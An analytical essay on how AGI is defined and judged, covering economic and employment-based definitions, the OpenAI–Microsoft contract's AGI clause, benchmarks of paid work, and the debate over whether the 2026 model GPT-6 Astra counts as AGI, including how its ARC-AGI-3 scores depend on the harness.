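Nils Nilsson's 2005 employment test predates OpenAI's charter and sets a lower standard of performance, because his machines only have to do jobs "acceptably", whereas OpenAI's have to do them better than people. Nilsson's test is more demanding in other respects. The sample jobs in a set of his lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, so his machines would need bodies. MIRI ranks his test as more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree. That seems right, since many graduates could not clean a hotel room or plan a convention acceptably without further training.

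Nilsson knew that a large collection of narrow programs could pass his test. He advised researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job instead, but he did not make this a condition for passing.

Other definitions concern what AI does to the economy as a whole. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He deliberately left out any comparison with human abilities, so that a system could be transformative while lacking many of them. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has suggested a numerical standard, which Reuters reports as 10% annual growth in the world economy. At that rate the economy would double in about seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

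Definitions of this kind are useful for preparing for upheaval, because they describe the upheaval itself. They are less useful for deciding what a machine can do. A narrow program that discovered how to make very cheap electricity might transform the world without being able to hold a conversation. A machine that could do every job might have no effect on the economy if its owner kept it in a laboratory. War or bad harvests could also keep economic growth below 10% while machines took over one profession after another.

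### What happens when machines make work cheap

The word "valuable" causes a less obvious problem, because machines change the prices used to measure their progress. Suppose an economy has only two tasks, A and B, and people spend $60 on A and $40 on B. Then machines take over A, and competition between their makers lowers its price to $5. At the old prices, machines now do 60% of the work by value, which is most of it. At the new prices, the same machines do only about 11% ($5 out of $45).

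The calculation assumes that people buy the same amount of A as before. They might buy much more, as people who would never have hired a translator now translate web pages all day. If they bought ten times as much, there would be four possible answers:

| Prices | Amount of A | Value of A | Value of B | Machines' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| New | Old | 5 | 40 | 11% |
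| Old | Ten times as much | 600 | 40 | 94% |
| New | Ten times as much | 50 | 40 | 56% |

An author who writes "most economically valuable work" without naming the prices and quantities hasn't chosen between these rows.

Measuring machines' share of work at current prices can hide almost any amount of progress. Suppose there are ten tasks worth $10 each, and machines take over nine of them, cutting the price of each to $1. The machines' work is then worth $9 and the remaining human task $10, so machines do nine tasks out of ten but only 47% of the work by value. This is similar to the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it, except that here the falling price discounts the machines' work without anyone changing their mind.

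The remedy is to fix a *base year* and value every task at that year's prices and quantities. If the definition used the year before machines took over A, their share would be 60% and stay there however cheap A became. Economists do the same to tell whether a country is producing more or only charging more.

A fixed base year goes out of date. A definition based on 2018 would give no weight to work that didn't exist then, such as being paid to check AI-written code, and it would still count work that nobody wants any more. An earlier base year makes the problem worse. Most American workers farmed in 1800, so at 1800 prices a fleet of driverless tractors and harvesters might do most economically valuable work. The fleet would then satisfy a literal reading of the charter, even though nobody would call it an AGI.

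National statisticians deal with outdated weights by updating them every year and linking the results into a chain. This works well for measuring growth, but the parts of a chained total no longer add up to the whole, so the machines' share can't be calculated from it. For a definition of AGI, it seems better to use a fixed base year, choose a recent one before testing any system, and publish the results for a few other years as well, so readers can see whether the conclusion would change if the base year were, say, 2018 instead of 2024.

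### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

The definition of AGI had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies used almost the same definition as OpenAI's charter, which also left "most" and "humans" unexplained.

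In December 2024 The Information reported that under a later agreement, from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Willison asks whether AGI now meant anything that could make $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to wording like the charter's. This reading fits the report better, because "only when" introduces a requirement without implying that meeting it is enough.

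The threshold was based on what investors were owed, not on any theory of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set out a goal of a $92 billion return for the company on about $13 billion invested. A profit test protected investors because OpenAI could not end their rights by announcing a scientific breakthrough before they had a prospect of being paid.

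Profit fails as a test of general intelligence because a company can make a large profit without AGI, or have AGI and make little profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody supposed that its search engine was an AGI. Three companies with equally good AGIs might compete until none of them made much profit, for the same reason that the price of task A fell to $5. A company that gave its AGI away would also fail the test. Profit depends on rivals, rents, wages, taxes and the price of electricity, as well as on what a machine can do.

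The reported profit test concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast what the systems could earn rather than add up actual profits. OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposing interests in that forecast. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pay investors to share the risk of a disaster. A reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what one such bond covered after a hurricane in 2008. Issuers have since moved towards events that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place, but nobody has found a similarly checkable event for AGI.

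Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would now include models developed after AGI. Two other terms depended on the panel's verdict:

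- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

A favourable verdict would have saved OpenAI this share of its revenue, which Reuters puts at about 20%. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a definition isn't false because its author profits from a particular verdict, but that the author's interest makes it less suitable as a public standard. The panel dealt with part of this problem by taking the verdict away from OpenAI, which helps when the parties distrust each other. But independent judges still need a specified standard, and the announcement didn't say how the experts would decide when machines had reached human level, a question Scientific American raised.

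They never had to. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but without exclusive rights. The announcement did not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the panel had been dropped too. Brockman later confirmed that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026).

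The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service prompted the negotiations, since Microsoft thought the plan might breach their contract. The difficulty of defining AGI therefore does not fully explain why the companies dropped the AGI condition. They replaced a condition that lawyers could have disputed for years with dates and a sum of money, as the issuers of catastrophe bonds had done. Reuters had reported earlier in the year that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI might depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI, so the Microsoft contract may not have been the last to use the term.

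The heads of both companies had been dismissive of the term while their contract relied on it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and The Decoder quotes Nadella as saying that it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for Microsoft to claim an AGI milestone. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it no longer expected AGI to arrive suddenly and saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That view of progress may be more accurate, but it makes AGI a poor trigger for a contract, because the parties need to know the day their rights change.

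### How the wording moves a forecast

Forecasters' answers depend on how the definition is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when two milestones would be reached. The first was that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, was that machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Aguilera Briones reports that the median dates by which the researchers gave each milestone an even chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers also gave machines a 10% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2027.

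The gap of 69 years is very hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. They were also told to ignore tasks for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Some may have thought that a job is more than its tasks, because someone has to notice what needs doing and combine the tasks. It may also be that only one version of the questionnaire brought particular professions to mind. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the date when experts expect AGI should add that the same survey produced 2116 for a closely related question.

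The AI Impacts milestones cover every task and every occupation, while OpenAI's charter requires only most work. The milestones also require machines to be cheaper than people, which the charter does not. A researcher who answered 2047 could therefore, without contradiction, expect machines to meet the charter's definition by 2035.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has an easier and a harder question about AGI, and neither mentions paid work. In the easier question, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a set of reading puzzles and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, high scores on exam questions and programming problems, and a robot that can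 assemble a model car from its instructions. A system could do all office work and still fail the harder question because it had no robot to assemble the car. The Metaculus date and a date from AI Impacts therefore answer different questions, though people often compare them.

### Testing AI on paid work

A more direct approach is to give AI systems work that people have been paid to do. OpenAI did this in 2025 with SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs that had earned people $1 million in total. A system's score is the amount it would have earned, and the best system in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about $400,000. SWE-Lancer solves the weighting problem by using prices that clients had already paid, but it covers only one profession.

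Later the same year OpenAI published GDPval, which covers 44 occupations from the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. It concentrates on work that people do mainly at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert in just under half the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its GPT-5.2.

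Whether a system meets the definition can depend on how draws are counted. Suppose a system wins 40% of its comparisons with experts, draws 20% and loses 40%. It does at least as well as the experts 60% of the time, which counts as "most" under Fortune's paraphrase of the charter. But it *outperforms* them only 40% of the time, so it doesn't meet OpenAI's actual wording. The experts are also a demanding standard, since many people who do these jobs for a living have much less experience.

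GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the system submits its work once. Tech Trenches points out that these one-shot tasks fall short of whole jobs, which people hold for months. An accountant also has to find out which files exist, chase a client who hasn't sent them, and remember in March what she agreed in January.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 whole projects collected from freelancers, including product animations, architectural plans and small video games. On average, each project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. Each AI system received the client's brief and files, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5%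 of the projects.

Two studies of paid work appeared within a few weeks of each other. The best AI matched experts about half the time in one and almost always failed in the other, the Remote Labor Index. These results are compatible because the projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer, and one corrupted file or misread drawing could ruin the whole delivery. Those projects also included far more visual and audio work, so the gap doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from length alone. All these figures describe systems from 2025 and are a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do. But they are still a good reason to check whether claims about the share of economically valuable work AI can do refer to tasks, projects or jobs.

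The Remote Labor Index also measures "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing a fixed bundle of projects. Suppose ten projects cost $1,000 each when people do them, and an AI can do one of them acceptably for $100. The bundle then costs $9,100 instead of $10,000, so autoflation is 9%. Because the bundle never changes, a project still counts after AI has made it cheap. Autoflation also accounts for the cost of using AI, so the million-dollar bookkeeper would contribute nothing. Like any fixed bundle, though, this one will eventually become outdated as clients stop wanting those 240 projects.

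### Being able to do the work and getting the job

These studies measure *capability*, or what a system can do when given the work, while employment figures and growth rates measure *adoption*, or what people use systems for. Reuters asks whether anyone can show that a system meets the charter's definition without deploying it, and what follows if laws or ethical objections slow its use. The charter's wording favours capability, because a system can be better than people at work that nobody lets it do.

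In many past cases, the adoption of a machine didn't match its capability. Lifts could run without an operator decades before most large buildings stopped employing one, partly because passengers didn't trust automatic lifts. Adoption can also come before capability. Supermarkets have replaced many cashiers with self-service tills that are no better than cashiers at scanning vegetables, because customers now do the work.

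The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, adds that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it. Measuring AI against human abilities may therefore be irrelevant to predicting how useful it will be. A dishwasher would do badly in a test of washing plates by hand, but it has replaced a great deal of that work. Davis's point counts against using human-level scores to predict unemployment. It also counts against the charter's definition if "outperform" means doing the work the way people have organised it. The fair comparison is between results, such as clean plates.

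Aguilera Briones tested several kinds of definition on the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that economic definitions couldn't settle the claim without evidence that the systems had replaced labour. This is right for definitions based on economic effects, but for the charter's definition it is the wrong evidence, or at least more than necessary. Researchers could give a system and a group of employees the same job for six months, with the same email account, colleagues and budget, and ask clients who didn't know which was which to judge the results. The experiment would be expensive and would have to cover a good sample of occupations, but researchers wouldn't have to wait for people to lose their jobs to find out whether the system can do the work.

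### Circularity, and the question economic definitions answer

If we replace "AGI" with a repaired version of the charter's definition, "AGI is possible" becomes "artefacts could, with little supervision, outperform the people who now do work that made up more than half the value of all paid work in 2018". The definition isn't circular, because the new sentence doesn't contain the words "intelligence" or "general", and we can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is true.

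OpenAI's definition also gives less support to the argument from human brains than most human-level definitions do, because it requires AGI to outperform people. Human brains show that a physical system can do most paid work as well as people do, but not that one can do it better. A perfect emulation of a good accountant's brain would produce work exactly as good as hers, which wouldn't meet the definition. Someone could reply that the emulation would run faster and never need sleep. This is plausible, but it is a further claim about machines that the existence of human brains doesn't establish.

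The prices used in an economic definition can still nearly determine whether AGI counts as possible. If work is valued at 1800 prices, farm machinery comes close to meeting the definition. At current prices, machines may have to take over almost all work before they account for more than half of its value. Neither choice makes the definition circular, but choosing one after seeing the results is much like deleting mending taps from the list of tasks.

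The more serious objection is that paid work and general intelligence are different things. A collection of narrow programs, each excellent at one occupation, could satisfy the charter even if none could learn anything new. A machine that could learn any subject as fast as a bright student might not satisfy it, because employers pay for finished work and the machine hasn't yet learned a trade. Defenders can answer that jobs are too varied and change too quickly for narrow programs, so only a general system could do most of them. They may be right, and Nilsson seems to have thought so. But this is a prediction about how engineers will automate work, and it could turn out false. People once assumed that only a general thinker could play superb chess, and they were wrong.

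People deciding when to retrain, what to tax or how to write a contract have good reason to prefer an economic definition of AGI that specifies the year, the comparator and the unit. Tests based on that definition also give some evidence about whether a machine can be generally intelligent, but anyone asking that question would also need to see how the system handles a job its engineers did not prepare it for.

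## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived: GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software such as browsers and spreadsheets. Within four days, OpenAI's president said he personally thought AGI was here, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said so without qualification, and the organisation behind one of Astra's most striking test results declined to agree.

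### Who said what

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Before the announcement, he had been vaguer, saying that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold" (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). That is partly a prediction about what people will agree to call AGI, so it could come true without giving anyone with a stricter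 definition a reason to change their mind.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI itself claimed that AGI had arrived. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Android Authority reported that Brockman did not declare this on OpenAI's behalf. The company's own material supports the second account. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and cites test scores as support. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that OpenAI's official account did not use the term AGI in its launch posts. On this evidence, Brockman stated a personal belief and OpenAI made no formal declaration.

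Someone else at the company may have disagreed with him. On 6 September, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive estimated the company was 80% of the way to AGI and would have an internal AGI system by the end of the year.

The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. The Next Web points out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained the model and invested $30 billion in the company in February. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but there is a larger problem: he didn't define AGI, so nobody can check his claim. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had already made the claim in its title in March, and if he was right then, AGI didn't arrive with Astra.

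ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested Astra and discussed the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since made large claims about AI without using the term AGI. He had recently dismissed it as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). At a conference in Abu Dhabi he said that AI is now smarter than the best human researchers in most cases, but he offered no specific evidence, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December he said OpenAI's next class of models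 would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Neither report of these claims mentions a declaration that AGI has arrived.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its third set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

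The test counts the actions a player takes, because someone who learns quickly wastes fewer moves. ARC Prize gave the games to about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People who never finished don't count, so the baseline is more demanding than a typical player's performance. In the more favourable of ARC Prize's two main set-ups, Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used, on average, about half as many actions per level as the baseline. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems solved.

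Here too, the comparison with humans depends on which human score is used. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, while The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* gives the average tester's score as 48%. Both figures can be right if different people solved different games.

### Why one model has two scores

Astra's best scores on the same games were 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

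A language model plays one of these games through a series of separate requests. In each one, the harness describes the state of the game, and the model reasons and replies. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning. A person playing under these conditions would forget everything between turns except what they had written down.

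The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both versions, although The Next Web describes this one as OpenAI's own harness.

The two best scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it replies:

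| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning. Extra effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the other, perhaps because a model that has lost its reasoning must work things out again. That can't be the whole explanation, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Preserving the reasoning also cut the cost of the test at maximum effort from about $26,000 to $17,000.

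### Whether to judge the model or the whole system

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, which is a good reason to use it for comparing models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. This is harder to defend, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the harness takes that ability away from the model. So 99.9% seems the fairer figure for judging whether an artefact performs as well as people do.

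A harness can also give a model too much help. If engineers had built a maze solver into the harness, they would deserve the credit for the solved mazes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For the game with the guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. Since Astra wrote these programs itself, they count as the system's own work. But the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with the human baseline.

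A human-level definition of AGI can apply to a model with its usual software as well as to the model alone, because both are artefacts. Anyone who claims that Astra is an AGI should therefore name the model, harness, tools and effort setting, and use the same combination for every task. Otherwise they could take the best results from different set-ups and attribute them all to a single system that nobody has built.

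A similar mistake is to credit Astra with another model's work. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous unsolved question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof. Astra formalised the proof, translating it into a language that a computer can check, and verified it.

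### The AGI Society's comparison

Neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, so the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The Society published the comparison on 10 September and says that none of these tests is generally accepted.

The Society lists Astra's results on recent benchmarks. Besides ARC-AGI-3, they include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI supplied many of these figures. The strongest results are in mathematics and puzzles, where answers are easy to check.

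For two older tests, the Society has only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from Astra's predecessors. One is Turing's imitation game. The earlier results suggest that Astra would do well, but training can change how a model talks, and a new trial would be cheap. The other is the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something its designers can't explain by its design. The result depends on how much the designers know, so a machine that passed could later fail because they understood it better, even if its abilities hadn't changed. Vannacci's standard has the same fault.

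The Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Its list of tests includes Wozniak's coffee test, the robot student and Nilsson's employment test. The benchmark scores above don't show how Astra would do on these tests.

The list also includes the ten tasks from Marcus's bet with Brundage about what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence that a system is general. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus brought up the tasks in his reply to Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions".

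Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Some are ordinary professional work, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. But three require books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays good enough for an Oscar and discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize. Seven successes are not enough to pass, so a system must succeed at one or more of these three. Hardly any human could pass. But Marcus and Brundage offer success only as evidence for generality, so a system could fail and still be an AGI. Forrester's objection would be decisive if they had said that every AGI must pass.

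The bet still has more than a year to run. Astra has done things that resemble two of the tasks, learning an unfamiliar video game and converting written proofs into a form a computer can check. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than commercial ones, and the proof task requires a system to handle whatever proof the judges choose, so one success isn't enough.

### Astra against each family of definition

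The table applies one definition from each of the five families to Astra.

| Family | Definition | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level performance | Chen and colleagues: cognitive abilities about as broad and deep as people's | Met, if they were right about earlier models | Mostly wording: whether performance is enough for intelligence |
| Human-like process | Subasioglu and Subasioglu: thinking in the manner in which humans think | Cannot be decided | Facts: how Astra works internally |
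| Competence across environments | Goertzel: achieving complex goals in complex environments with limited resources | Cannot be decided | Wording: the definition has no pass mark |
| Share of tasks done | Nilsson: doing the jobs people ordinarily do, acceptably | Not met | Facts: Astra has no body, and the jobs include cleaning |
| Economic work | OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not measured | Both: nobody has tested whole jobs, and "most" has no unit |

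The result under ARC Prize's definition would also be "not measured", because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire and the puzzles test only some of those skills. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

More evidence could change some of these verdicts. If OpenAI published Astra's architecture, which Brockman declined to discuss with Stratechery, Subasioglu and Subasioglu could compare it with their requirements. Engineers could connect Astra to a robot and see whether it can clean a hotel room. But more tests would help in applying the charter's definition only after someone had settled what its wording means.

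OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In comments to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans AI must be smarter than, at what, and with what tools. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold any confident verdict, including the verdict that Astra is not AGI.

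Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Researchers can look for such failures, but a single one would rule Astra out as AGI only if the definition requires success at every task people can do, or at that task in particular.

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed researchers who disagree more about wording than about facts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do many things they weren't directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, says that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Both can accept the same facts about how much text the models were trained on and what they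 can do with it.

Goertzel told Musser that he has been using Astra, and that he could do everything it does himself, only more slowly. This is compatible with calling it human-level, since a system exactly as capable as Goertzel would fit the same description. The relevant question is whether he can do things that Astra can't. He does say that it lacks a creative spark, and he could make this testable by naming work that requires one.

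### Agreeing on a definition first

Aguilera Briones proposes settling the definition before judging the claim. His framework, DAF-AGI, scores each candidate definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. A separate audit asks who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the standard. He also wants the choices within a definition stated explicitly, including which humans, tasks, and conditions it refers to. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the conditions can matter.

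He tested the framework on the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency did not. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and chose and scored the definitions himself, so others still need to check whether they would reach the same scores. Some of the evidence is already out of date. The best entry in a 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, and Astra has now solved nearly all of a newer set. This weakens the case that AI doesn't meet the definition based on learning efficiency, though the definition itself hasn't changed.

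Under this procedure, Huang's claim would fail before anyone looked at the evidence, because it comes with no definition of AGI. ARC Prize did much better because it had a definition and had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's results, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It still needs to specify what evidence would be enough, since no finite set of games could show that a system can acquire every human skill.

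Getting people to agree on a definition would be difficult. Companies would push for one that their products meet, and Aguilera Briones doubts that evidence about capabilities will end the dispute, because calling something intelligent is partly a way of praising it. But a company can do much of what he asks without anyone else's agreement. It can publish its definition, the exact system it will test and the pass mark before it runs the test. Critics who reject the definition could still check whether the system meets it.

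TRT World quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that differences between definitions of AGI "didn't matter much" when every system was far from the threshold, but that the details become relevant as AI gets closer. On the tests from Hendrycks's team, for example, GPT-4 scored 27% and would have failed whether the pass mark was 50% or 100%, but GPT-5 scored 57% and would have passed at 50% and failed at 100%.

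OpenAI has since proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the meaning of "AGI". Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises a 30 November essay in which the company suggests capability thresholds that developers should not pass without showing that they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI would base these mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Such a threshold is much easier to check than performance at "most economically valuable work". But perplexity depends on the text being predicted and how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both before comparing their models.
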